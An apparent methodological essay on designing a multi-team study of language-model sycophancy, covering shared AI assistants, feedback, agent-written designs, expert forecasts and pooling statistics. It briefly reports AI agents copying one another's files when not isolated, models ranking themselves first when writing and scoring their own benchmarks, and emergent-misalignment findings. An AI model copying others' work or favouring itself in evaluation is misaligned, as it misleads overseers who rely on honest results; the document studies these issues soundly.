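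Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents searched, and the agents' final choices widened the gap. This may be why beliefs alone mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Across the four questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 alternatives. In a many-designs study, reviewers who see only the final prompts would also not know what a team had rejected, which is another reason to require a log of every version a team tried.

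### Do teams that share an assistant still count as independent?

An AI assistant could add a lot of correlation between teams' designs if it suggests the scenario, the wording and the scoring rule, but probably adds little if it only corrects grammar.

Suppose forty of the sixty teams in the running example use the same assistant, and their designs' deviations from the average effect correlate at 0.2 as a result. With a τ of 8 points, the standard error of the average rises from 1.2 to 2.7 points. If all sixty teams used that assistant, τ would appear to be only about 7.2 points, because it is estimated from differences between designs, which exclude any deviation they share.

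Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for experimental designs, but there is a good deal of research on ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people and language models in five datasets and found that the models' ideas were more alike in every one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise found that models' research ideas covered a substantially narrower range than researchers' ideas.

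*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known work on similarity between models, probably overstates how similar they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would be less alike anyway. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

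A model's suggestions also depend on what people bring to the conversation. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model suggested a research direction for each of 24 researchers, based on their profiles. Only four of the suggestions were near-duplicates of another. Design teams would probably overlap more, since they would all be asking about the same question.

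Using several assistants helps only partly. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) scored the variety of research ideas at 0.554 for AI agents and 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. Comparing ideas from different models raised the agents' score to 0.570, closing about a third of the gap. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that models from different companies converged on similar solutions, even when prompts made the individual ideas more novel. If the forty teams above were split evenly among four assistants, and designs from different assistants still correlated at 0.1, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 2.7.

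### Banning, declaring or assigning assistants

A ban on AI agents would remove their shared influence if everyone obeyed it, and it might not make the designs worse. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned researchers to check published studies without AI, with ChatGPT's help, or with ChatGPT doing most of the work. Teams that had ChatGPT's help did better than teams led by it but no better than teams without AI, though checking a study is a different task from designing one.

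Coordinators can't enforce a ban on AI assistants when teams work in their own offices for several weeks. A ban would also change what the study estimates, because the average effect is supposed to cover the designs that competent teams write, and many of them now write with an assistant.

Asking teams to declare which AI assistants they used takes almost no effort and lets the coordinators check whether designs made with the same assistant give similar results. The answers need to be specific, because "we used Claude" could mean that Claude fixed some code or came up with the experiment. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data, and the same rule would work here. However, teams choose their own assistants, so a difference between two groups of designs might come from the teams rather than the assistants.

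Random assignment solves that problem but creates others. Some teams will dislike their assigned assistant and quietly use another. The study would also have only about an even chance of detecting that the assistant mattered, assuming four assistants, fifteen teams on each and a correlation of 0.2.

A better compromise is to ban AI only at the start. Each team would write a one-page outline of its design without AI and submit it under seal, and could then use any assistant for the questions, code and details. Some teams will cheat, but a ban that lasts an afternoon is easier to follow than one that lasts weeks. The coordinators can also have raters compare the outlines with the final designs. If the final designs resemble one another more than the outlines did, the assistants are one likely reason.

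### When the assistant is also a model under test

A team may ask Claude to write its 200 questions, and the coordinators may then use those questions to test Claude. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models wrote translation tests and scored the results, and each model ranked itself first. This self-bias was smaller when a model wrote the test but didn't score it. *Silencer* (2025) found the same kind of bias in tests of mathematical reasoning and language understanding, and identified several causes.

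Those tests measured skill, and the direction of the bias is less clear for sycophancy. A general tendency to answer "yes" would cancel out between the two conditions. But a model might write questions that are easy for it, and it could then look less sycophantic than a model for which they are hard. In the temperature formula from earlier, a user's belief that raises the score for "yes" by 1 adds 24 percentage points to the share of "yes" answers when the model is close to evenly split (from −0.5 to 0.5), but only 3 points when it already almost always says "yes" (from 3 to 4).

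The coordinators should leave the choice of assistant open, since restricting teams to the three pilot models would push all sixty teams onto three assistants. They should also report the average without the affected results. The study has at most two models from any developer, so a design written with one company's assistant would keep at least eight of its ten models in that average.

### What feedback did to 164 finance teams

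The second question is whether teams should ever see one another's work. Menkveld and colleagues gave their teams 720 million trade records and six hypotheses, and asked them to work in "absolute secrecy" at first. The teams could then revise their estimates after comments from two anonymous reviewers, again after reading the five top-rated papers, and a third time without having to supply code for their numbers.

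Over all four stages, the interquartile range of the estimates fell by 47.2%, and the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell by 68.2%. The changes between stages were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, so it's unclear whether the comments or the top papers contributed more to this. The study also had no group that revised without feedback, so some of the convergence may have come from having more time to find mistakes.

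When analysts converge, they may be correcting errors, which is useful, but convergence among design teams also makes τ look smaller. If feedback cut τ by 47%, from 8 points to 4.2, the reported standard error of the average would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. The average would look more precise even if the teams had only copied the same few designs.

Complete separation avoids this, but it leaves in flaws that a colleague would have quickly spotted. Teams could instead submit a sealed first design, then have the option to revise it after reading one another's work. This keeps the first designs independent and lets teams fix such flaws. It also shows how much the designs converge after the exchange. The main average and τ should use only the first designs.

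Revisions fit easily into the schedule because each team already reads and rates ten other designs before the main run. The coordinators can pass on the raters' comments but should withhold the scores, since the agents' behaviour suggests that a list of winners encourages copying. They should also withhold the results, or teams will revise towards the effect they want. A later run is still comparable with the first if the revised designs run only on the five open-weight models, because their weights stay fixed. The later run would need at most 120,000 more answers, but the coordinators would have to check every revised design again.

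### Designs written by agents

AI agents could also write their own designs. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the median first-stage analysis cost $3.17, so forty agent-written designs might cost a few hundred dollars even if designing takes more work than analysing. The coordinators could also use agents for experiments on the design process that would be hard to run with people, such as telling half the agents which result to expect. With twenty designs in each half, though, they would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

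Agents can't yet replace human teams. All 150 agents in that experiment estimated trends by regression, and none used the relative changes that 58% of the human finance teams had preferred, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year. But in *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) also found a narrow range of methods when GPT-5.2 repeated the human teams' task. On the more complex hypotheses, its estimates were less spread out than the human ones and centred on different values. These differences remained when they compared the agents with only the best human work. They don't claim that the humans were right, but replacing the human teams with agents would have changed the study's average and usually reduced the disagreement.

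*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar gap in research proposals. Agents often chose the same problems as human researchers, for the same reasons, but almost never the same approach. In a many-designs study, the coordinators supply the problem, so teams mainly contribute the approach. Agents might therefore add designs that no human team would think of, but miss many that human teams would write.

A separate, labelled group of agent-written designs would test this directly, because human and agent designs would address the same question and run on the same models. With sixty human and forty agent designs, the study could detect a difference in τ if one value were about 1.5 times the other, though sampling error would raise that threshold somewhat. Designs by the same model may not be independent, which would weaken the comparison further.

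The agents need to be isolated from one another as much as people do. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's files. The agents' analyses also need checking, since the auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues rejected 23% of analyses even when the instructions were neutral. The coordinators should also keep complete logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or activity records needed to reproduce a run.

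The independence clause would read:

Within a week of receiving its question, each team will submit a sealed one-page outline of its design, written without AI. The team may then use any AI assistant, but must submit the full conversations with its final design and state which assistants it used and for what. Coordinators will report whether designs made with the same assistant give similar results. They will also report the pooled effect after excluding results where the model tested has the same developer as an assistant that wrote prompts or questions for the design. The judge model for the standard scoring rule will not be a model in the study. Teams will work separately until all designs are final, and only these designs will count towards the main average and τ. Once teams have rated one another's designs, each will receive the raters' comments without the scores and may submit one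 revision within four weeks. Teams will not learn the model versions or any results until all revisions are in. Coordinators will run the revised designs on the open-weight models and report the results separately. They will also have AI agents write forty designs, ten with each of four models from different developers. Each agent will work in isolation with the same instructions as the human teams, and its design must pass the same checks. Coordinators will label these designs as AI-written, report their results separately, and publish the agents' prompts and complete logs. They will never replace a human team's design with an agent's.

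## Collecting expert forecasts before the results are known

Once the designs are final, and before any model has answered a question, the coordinators can ask researchers to predict the results. Their forecasts will show whether the results were surprising, which is hard to judge fairly afterwards, and whether experts can predict a design's results by reading it.

In early 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give dangerous advice and praise Nazis, an effect called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports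 that when people on Twitter later said they had expected the finding, Evans pointed to the survey.

Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea because it didn't reveal what the team had found. But a rating of surprise can't be right or wrong, so the survey couldn't measure how accurate the researchers were. Evans also calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites it as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small survey.

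### What 141 researchers predicted

The 141 forecasters in Landy and colleagues' study, nearly all academics, read the materials and planned analysis for each of the 64 designs, then predicted its effect size and the probability of a significant result in the direction the original researchers had expected. This took more than eight hours on average, and only about a fifth of the people who opened the survey finished it.

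Every forecaster who finished the survey could become a co-author. Half the forecasters, chosen at random, could also earn up to $60 for accuracy, but the payment made no significant difference to how accurate they were. Landy and colleagues suggest that the sums may have been too small, or that people willing to complete such a long survey were already motivated.

The average forecasts correlated .71 with the first run's effect sizes and .59 with whether the results were statistically significant. The forecasters were also about right on the average effect, predicting 0.25 when the actual average was 0.31.

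The forecasters predicted differences between hypotheses better than differences between designs. Landy and colleagues used regressions to compare individual forecasts with the results. When a forecaster predicted an effect larger by 1 for one hypothesis than for another, in designs by the same team, the actual effect was larger by 0.228 on average. When a forecaster predicted the same difference between two designs testing the same hypothesis, the actual difference was 0.097 on average.

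Just knowing that outrageous offers annoy people helps a forecaster predict how results will differ across hypotheses. Predicting differences within a hypothesis requires foreseeing how a particular phrase or rating scale will change the answers. But the gap between the coefficients probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Random error in the forecasts pulls both coefficients towards zero, and it lowers the within-hypothesis coefficient more because the forecasts have less real variation there.

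### What the correlation hides

The average forecasts for the 64 designs had a standard deviation of 0.10, while the actual effects had one of 0.56. Forecasts should vary less than results, because nobody can foresee everything. If *r* is the correlation between them, the forecasts that minimise squared error have a standard deviation of

r × (standard deviation of the results) = 0.71 × 0.56 = 0.40

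The average forecasts should therefore have varied about four times as much as they did. The correlation doesn't show this, because multiplying every forecast by four wouldn't change it. Predicting 0.25 for every design would have given a typical error of 0.56, and the average forecasts reduced that only to about 0.50.

The average forecasts don't show whether each forecaster expected the designs to agree, because averaging can hide the differences they predicted. If half the forecasters expect a large effect from design A and none from design B, and the other half expect the reverse, everyone predicts a big difference but the average forecasts for A and B are the same. The published regressions imply that individual forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.4, but some of that must come from people who predicted large effects for every design, so it doesn't show how much each person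 expected the designs to differ. The survey had no question about this, so a new one should include a question about τ.

### How well other forecasters have done

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field didn't predict who would be accurate. As a group, the experts were more accurate than the non-experts, but no better at ranking the incentives.

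A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions for researchers. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the results quite well. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Bowen (2022) also found that behavioural scientists' predictions were noisy and too optimistic, and that simple models predicted at least as well. Forecasts therefore need a baseline for comparison.

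*Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) is the most relevant study for forecasting τ because it asked experts how results would change when the experiment changed. The experts expected sizeable differences between demographic groups, but the results were fully stable across them. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Experts Are Often Bad at Predicting Test Results*, the study asked 70 behavioural experts, and Pope concluded that people are worse at judging what generalises than they think.

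Those experts expected too much variation, while the average forecasts in the psychology study varied too little. The studies concern different kinds of variation, so they don't contradict each other, but they provide no simple rule for correcting forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to counter overestimation, but shrinking the average forecasts for the 64 psychology designs would have made their spread even less realistic. The coordinators should therefore publish the original forecasts and report any corrected ones separately.

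Language models could forecast the results of all sixty designs for very little money. A model asked to forecast a published experiment may simply remember the result. The discussion of *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* suggests checking for this by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking what it can recall. A new many-designs study avoids this problem because its results don't exist yet. *Strangers to Themselves* gives little reason to expect accurate forecasts, since its models predicted their own behaviour poorly. But they were predicting differences between subjects and situations, so it is still worth testing whether models can predict differences between designs.

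### What to ask

Forecasters in the running example should predict four quantities, each with a median and an 80% interval. The median is the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and the interval is the range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Quantity | Question | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect | What will the average effect be across all designs and models? | 0 points (−17 to 17) |
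| τ | How much will the true effects vary between designs? | 15 points (8 to 39) |
| Reversed designs | What percentage of designs will have an effect opposite in sign to the pooled effect? | 22% (0% to 46%) |
| Single designs | What will this design's average effect be across the models? | The forecaster's own pooled effect, for every design |

The first three baselines come from earlier many-designs studies, with effects converted at 5 percentage points for each 0.1 in Cohen's *d*. Landy and colleagues' first run and Huber and colleagues' study gave five pooled effects measured in *d*, and four of them were no larger than 0.33, or 17 points. The five values of τ had a median of 0.30 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. Effects were reversed in 14 of the 64 designs in Landy and colleagues' first run, and the share ranged from zero for the hypothesis about extreme offers to 46% for the one about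 prejudice. These baselines are fairly easy to beat because they rest on only five or six hypotheses.

Few people have an intuition for τ, so the organisers can ask forecasters how far apart the designs at the 10th and 90th percentiles will be. Dividing the answer by 2.56 gives τ if the distribution is normal. A gap of about 20 points corresponds to a τ of 8 points.

A forecaster's answers may also contradict one another. If the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation (τ) of 8, about 11% of them are negative. Sampling error would raise the observed share a little, but not enough to match a forecast of 40%. The survey should flag the mismatch but let the forecaster keep the answer, since the effects may not be normally distributed.

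In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) tested how the survey format affects forecasts. They collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three development programmes. People given a slider from −1 to 1 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.21, while those given one from −0.5 to 0.5 predicted 0.12. Neither the choice of units nor the size of the effect in a worked example made a difference. Typed answers had about the same average as slider answers but varied more. Typing is the better choice here because the coordinators don't have to set a range that might suggest an answer.

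### A scoring rule

Landy and colleagues paid for effect-size forecasts according to how close a single number came to the result. This gave forecasters no reason to say how unsure they were. A better rule scores the median and the interval together:

score = |y − m| + 0.2 × (u − l) + 2 × d

Here *y* is the result, *m* is the median, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval. The term *d* is the distance by which the result misses the interval, and is zero if the result falls inside. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest median and 80% interval. Suppose the pooled effect turns out to be 10 points.

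| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval | Error of median | Penalty for width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 to 25 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 13 to 15 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| C | 15 | −30 to 60 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 23 |
| Baseline | 0 | −17 to 17 | 10 | 6.8 | 0 | 16.8 |

B's median is closer than A's, but B scores worse because of overconfidence. C's interval is so wide that the baseline does better.

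The baseline for single designs comes from the forecaster's own earlier answers. For example, someone who expects a pooled effect of 10 points and a τ of 8 gets a baseline of 10 for every design, with an interval from about 0 to 20, widened slightly to allow for sampling error. If their forecasts for individual designs are no more accurate than this baseline, reading the designs didn't help them predict the results.

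The coordinators already try every design on a test model outside the study, so they can also use each design's effect on that model as a forecast, which is a tougher comparison for the experts. If these forecasts have smaller errors than the experts' medians, running a new sycophancy test on a spare model is a better way to predict its result than asking an expert.

With sixty designs, the estimate of τ will be uncertain by roughly 10%, so the coordinators shouldn't read much into small differences between forecasters' scores on τ.

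### Who should forecast, and what they should see

The main group of forecasters should be researchers from outside the project who have worked with language models. They needn't be experts on sycophancy, because field expertise has helped little elsewhere, but the survey should record their experience so that the coordinators can check whether it improves forecasts here.

DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough to estimate an average forecast precisely. That should be enough for the pooled effect, but telling designs apart takes more forecasters. If the variation between forecasters in the psychology study was mostly independent noise, averaging 30 forecasts per design instead of 141 would have reduced the correlation from .71 to about .6, and averaging 15 would have reduced it to about .5. If 120 outside forecasters each read 15 randomly chosen designs, each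 of the sixty designs would get 30 forecasts. At the psychology survey's pace, this would take each person about two hours.

Forecasters should answer the three general questions first, using only the hypothesis and the public rules. After the survey locks those answers, it can show them their 15 designs. For each design, they need both versions of the prompt, ten sample questions and the scoring rule. They shouldn't see the team's name, its pilot results or other people's ratings. They also shouldn't learn the model versions, because that information could leak to the design teams, who don't have it while they are revising.

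Forecasters could also run the prompts on a chatbot before answering, which wasn't possible in the psychology study. They would learn little about one design from ten questions per condition, because the standard error would be about 22 percentage points. Pooling the questions from all 15 designs would reduce it to about 6 points and give them a fair idea of the average effect. This is another reason to lock the general answers first. The coordinators can forbid such trials but can't detect them. Large prizes for accuracy would make cheating more attractive, and payment didn't help in the psychology study.

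Members of the design teams may forecast too, but the coordinators should report these forecasts separately, because team members have pilot results that outsiders lack and may hope for a particular result. Each member already rates ten designs, so they can forecast the results of those ten and of their own. They should submit the ratings first, because someone who has just predicted a large effect may rate the design more favourably. The coordinators shouldn't forecast, because they have seen the test model's results.

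The organisers should seal every forecast before data collection starts. Landy and colleagues were still recruiting forecasters after their first run had ended. Those forecasters hadn't seen the results, but sealing the forecasts before any results exist ensures that none can leak to the forecasters.

### Why forecasts should not weight the designs

If experts predict the differences between designs well, readers can put some trust in expert opinion about tests that nobody has compared. If not, a panel's view that a test is sound is weak evidence of what other reasonable tests would find. Forecasts also make a small effect more informative. A pooled effect of 2 points would be an important result if most experts had expected 20, though without the forecasts the study might look like a failure. DellaVigna and colleagues argue that such comparisons could reduce the bias against publishing null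 results.

If the coordinators gave more weight to designs that forecasters expected to work, the pooled effect would no longer estimate the average over the designs that competent teams write. Suppose half the designs have an effect of 20 points, half have none, and forecasters correctly guess which are which. Giving the first half three times the weight raises the pooled effect from 10 points to 15. The study would then appear to confirm the experts' expectations, partly because those expectations had determined the weights.

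DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to accurate forecasters, but this changes only the average forecast, not the experimental results. They also show how forecasts can help researchers plan experiments with more statistical power. This helps when choosing which treatment to test, but using forecasts to choose designs would bring back the selection that a random draw is meant to prevent.

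The forecasting clause would read:

After all designs are final, coordinators will recruit at least 120 outside researchers who have worked with language models. Each will first forecast the pooled effect, τ, and the percentage of designs whose effect has the opposite sign, using only the main question and the public rules. Coordinators will lock these answers, then show each forecaster 15 randomly chosen designs and ask for each design's average effect across the models. For every forecast, forecasters will type a median and an 80% interval. They will not see team names, ratings, pilot results or model versions, and may not run the designs. Members of design teams may forecast their own design and the ten they rate, after submitting their ratings. Coordinators will not forecast, but will put the same questions to at least three language models outside the study, without tools. They will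 report the forecasts of outside researchers, design teams and language models separately. They will close the survey and publish a salted hash of all forecasts before data collection. They will score the forecasts by the registered rule, and compare them with the registered baselines and the effects on the test model. They will call the pooled effect surprising if it falls outside the 80% intervals of more than half the outside forecasters. They will publish every forecast without names, and will not use forecasts to choose, exclude or weight designs.

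## Pooling results across designs and models

The coordinators need to decide how to calculate the pooled effect and τ before they can score forecasts of them. Huber and colleagues could use a standard random-effects analysis because each of their designs gave one result from its own participants. In the running example, sixty designs each run on ten models, which gives a grid of 600 results. The analysis has to separate differences between designs from differences between models.

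### How much results vary in the social sciences

Holzmeister and colleagues re-estimated heterogeneity in published projects that varied only the population, only the design or only the analysis. Their main measure is *H*, the factor by which researchers would have to multiply a study's standard error σ to allow for heterogeneity:

H = √(σ² + τ²) / σ

Here τ is the standard deviation of true effects across whatever the project varied. An *H* of 1 means no heterogeneity, and an *H* of 2 means the real uncertainty is twice the reported uncertainty.

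| What varied | Estimates | Median *H* | Range of *H* | Median τ (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70, from 13 papers | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 (46 estimates) |
| Design | 11, from 2 papers | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5, from 3 papers | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | Not in these units |

Even the smallest values of *H* for design and analysis are a serious problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that a researcher who ignores heterogeneity when *H* is 2 has a 33% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

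The comparison between the rows is less reliable. *H* depends on how many people each study tested, so two projects with the same τ can have different values of *H*. The τ column avoids this problem, and it still shows about four times as much variation across designs as across populations. But all the design estimates come from two projects, and many of the effects in the population studies were close to zero in every population, so they had little room to vary. The analysis estimates are the least certain. The highest, from the red-card study, falls from 12.69 to 2.72 when two outliers are removed.

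### Whether populations vary little depends on which ones researchers choose

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) object in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any estimate of population heterogeneity depends on which populations researchers sample. They calculated values of *H* from 1.7 to 9.6 using data from their own earlier work.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, accept the argument in principle but dispute the numbers. Some of the estimates came from only two samples, which is too few to measure heterogeneity. The critics also left out a fifth effect, for which *H* was 1.0. Across ten online samples, Holzmeister and colleagues estimate *H* at between 1.0 and 3.2 for the five effects, or between 1.0 and 1.6 after excluding people who failed an attention check.

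Removing those people cut the data by more than a third, and smaller samples reduce *H* even if τ stays the same. This explains only part of the drop, since the loss of data alone would have lowered *H* from 3.2 to about 2.6. Inattention therefore probably caused much of the variation. But a website where many people are inattentive is arguably a different population, so excluding them also removes some of what the critics wanted to measure.

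Coordinators face the same problem with models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memories, using five prompt formats. Three of the models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers to be included in the main analysis. The other five ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95, whereas Claude's correlations with them were only 0.13 to 0.54. Some of that difference may be noise from Claude's missing answers, but excluding the three models made the panel look much more uniform.

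The variation between models in the running example will therefore describe only the ten models on the list, and a different list could give a very different figure. Because the result depends on which models are included, the coordinators also have a reason to keep models that often refuse. The analysis needs a method that can handle missing data, so that the coordinators don't have to drop a model over a few missing cells.

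### Points, odds or standard deviations

Three common effect sizes suit yes-or-no outcomes. The risk difference is the change in percentage points. The log odds ratio is the change in ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers that endorse the belief. Researchers can calculate Cohen's *d* from the log odds ratio:

d = log odds ratio × √3/π ≈ 0.55 × log odds ratio

This conversion assumes that a yes or no comes from an underlying leaning that follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

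| Endorsement without the user's belief | With it | Risk difference | Log odds ratio | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 15 points | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 54% | 4 points | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points | 1.65 | 0.91 |

The risk difference is the easiest to understand, and the hypothesis clause already defines the effect that way. But effects shrink near 0% and 100%, so two designs may give different risk differences even if the user's statement influences the models equally. Log odds avoid this problem, but on that scale the change from 95% to 99%, which few users would notice, is ten times as large as the change from 50% to 54%.

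Log odds also depend on how varied a design's questions are. Suppose the user's belief adds exactly 1 to the log odds of every question, and half the questions start at 10% and half at 90%. Overall endorsement rises from 50% to about 60%, a log odds ratio of 0.39. From the same answers, one analyst could report 1 by taking the log odds of each question and then averaging, while another could report 0.39 by averaging first.

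The best approach is to fit the statistical model in log odds, which keeps its predictions between 0% and 100%, and then convert the results to percentage points. Cohen's *d* is mainly useful for comparing the results with human studies.

Neither scale can recover information when a design puts a model's answers at the floor or ceiling. In one format, Hung asked models how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and Claude answered zero to every question that could be scored. If a model endorses every belief in both conditions, the effect is zero and its usual standard error is also zero, so a naive analysis would treat that cell as perfectly precise. The coordinators should keep such cells, since excluding them would change which beliefs the average covers, but should also report the results without them.

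### Why I² will be close to 100%

Huber and colleagues preferred τ to I² because I² rises with the amount of data, as its formula shows:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Collecting more answers reduces σ but leaves τ unchanged. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008) by artificially enlarging the trials in a medical meta-analysis. The estimates of τ² stayed the same on average, while I² rose to nearly 100%.

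The table shows what happens when each design's standard error starts at 3.5 points.

| Amount of data | I² if τ is 8 points | I² if τ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 8% |
| 10 times as much | 98% | 45% |
| 100 times as much | 99.8% | 89% |

By a common convention, an I² of 75% counts as large heterogeneity. With enough answers, designs would pass that threshold even if their true effects typically differed from the average by only one point. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026), a review of meta-analysis methods, concludes that such fixed thresholds have no theoretical justification.

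*H* has the same flaw, and so does a suggestion in the earlier version of the paper by Holzmeister and colleagues. They propose that a single study report the value of *H* at which its result would stop being significant, and compare it with fixed benchmarks such as 2 for large heterogeneity. An effect of 10 points with a standard error of 0.35 would stay significant up to an *H* of about 15, well above that benchmark. But if τ is 8 points, *H* at that standard error is about 23, and the result would not be significant. It is better to report τ in percentage points.

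### Separating designs from models

For design *i* on model *j*, the basic random-effects model becomes

yᵢⱼ = μ + Dᵢ + Mⱼ + (DM)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning in the running example | How to reduce its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The average effect of stating a belief | |
| Dᵢ | This design gives larger or smaller effects than average on all models | More designs |
| Mⱼ | This model moves more or less than average in all designs | More models |
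| (DM)ᵢⱼ | This design has an unusual effect on this particular model | More of either |
| eᵢⱼ | Luck in the questions and the answers | More questions, then more answers |

The variance of D shows how much the choice of design affects results on average across models, and the variance of M shows whether some models are consistently more sycophantic than others. The interaction, DM, determines whether a single design is enough to rank the models. If its variance is large, Claude may look worse than GPT in one team's design and better in another's.

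Hung's study shows that interactions can be large. Only 2.7% of the variance in the scores came from preferences that a model kept across formats, while 18.6% came from particular combinations of model, format and outcome. The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.348 with five formats and five answers per question. Doubling the number of answers would have raised it to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would have raised it to 0.516. Based on the same figures, even infinitely many answers with five formats would raise it to only about 0.42.

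Two of the five formats gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99) and another two gave similar results (0.86), so the study had fewer than five distinct formats. It also concerns models' preferences about their own future, on which they may have no settled view, so sycophancy could well be more stable.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found something similar with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The published scores of four models differed by up to 0.102, but averaging over 36 versions of the surrounding prompt cut the gap to 0.023. Most of the apparent difference therefore depended on the prompt.

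The 36 prompts combined each of six versions of one part with each of six versions of another. The estimated reliability was 0.629 in an analysis that treated the prompts as independent and 0.257 in one that accounted for the shared parts. The coordinators of the running example could make the same mistake by counting sixty designs and their sixty reworded versions as 120 independent designs.

### Repeated answers and shared errors

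Treating repeated answers to one question as independent can badly understate the standard error. With the invented figures used earlier in the formula for a design's standard error, asking 100 questions 100 times each gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Treating the 10,000 answers per condition as independent would give 0.7 points.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as researchers added items, because the intervals left out variation from prompts and judge models. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

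Each question appears in both conditions, so the coordinators can report intervals for the differences within items, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises. But all ten models answer the same 200 questions. If a team happens to draw questions with large effects, most models will show large effects, and averaging over models won't correct for that. With 200 questions, this adds at most 1.4 points to a design's error, which would raise an apparent τ of 8 points only to 8.1.

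Using one judge model to score all sixty designs is a bigger worry, because adding more designs won't average out its mistakes. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight answers per item cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

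That benchmark measured how often answers were safe. The running example compares two conditions, so a judge's errors do the most harm if they differ between them. It therefore makes sense to rescore all the answers with two other judge models and check whether the average effect or τ changes.

### Are the ten models a sample?

The standard error depends on whether the models are a fixed list or a sample, because sampling adds variation from which models the coordinators happened to draw. Messing treats prompts and items as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. Hung treats models as random.

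*New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

In the running example, questions and designs should be random effects, because people want to know about questions and designs that nobody has written yet. Models should be fixed effects, because the coordinators limit their conclusions to the ten on the list.

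### Twenty designs on eight models

Suppose a smaller study has 20 designs and 8 models. The standard deviations, in log odds, are 0.5 for designs, 0.3 for models and 0.2 for their interaction. Near an even split, 0.1 in log odds is about 2.5 percentage points, so these designs vary by about 12 points, somewhat more than the 8 used so far. If sampling error is negligible and the models are a sample, the variance of the average effect is

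0.5²/20 + 0.3²/8 + 0.2²/(20 × 8) = 0.0125 + 0.01125 + 0.00025 = 0.024

The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.155. If the models are a fixed list, the middle term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.113.

| Study | Standard error, models as a sample | Standard error, models fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 designs, 8 models | 0.155 | 0.113 |
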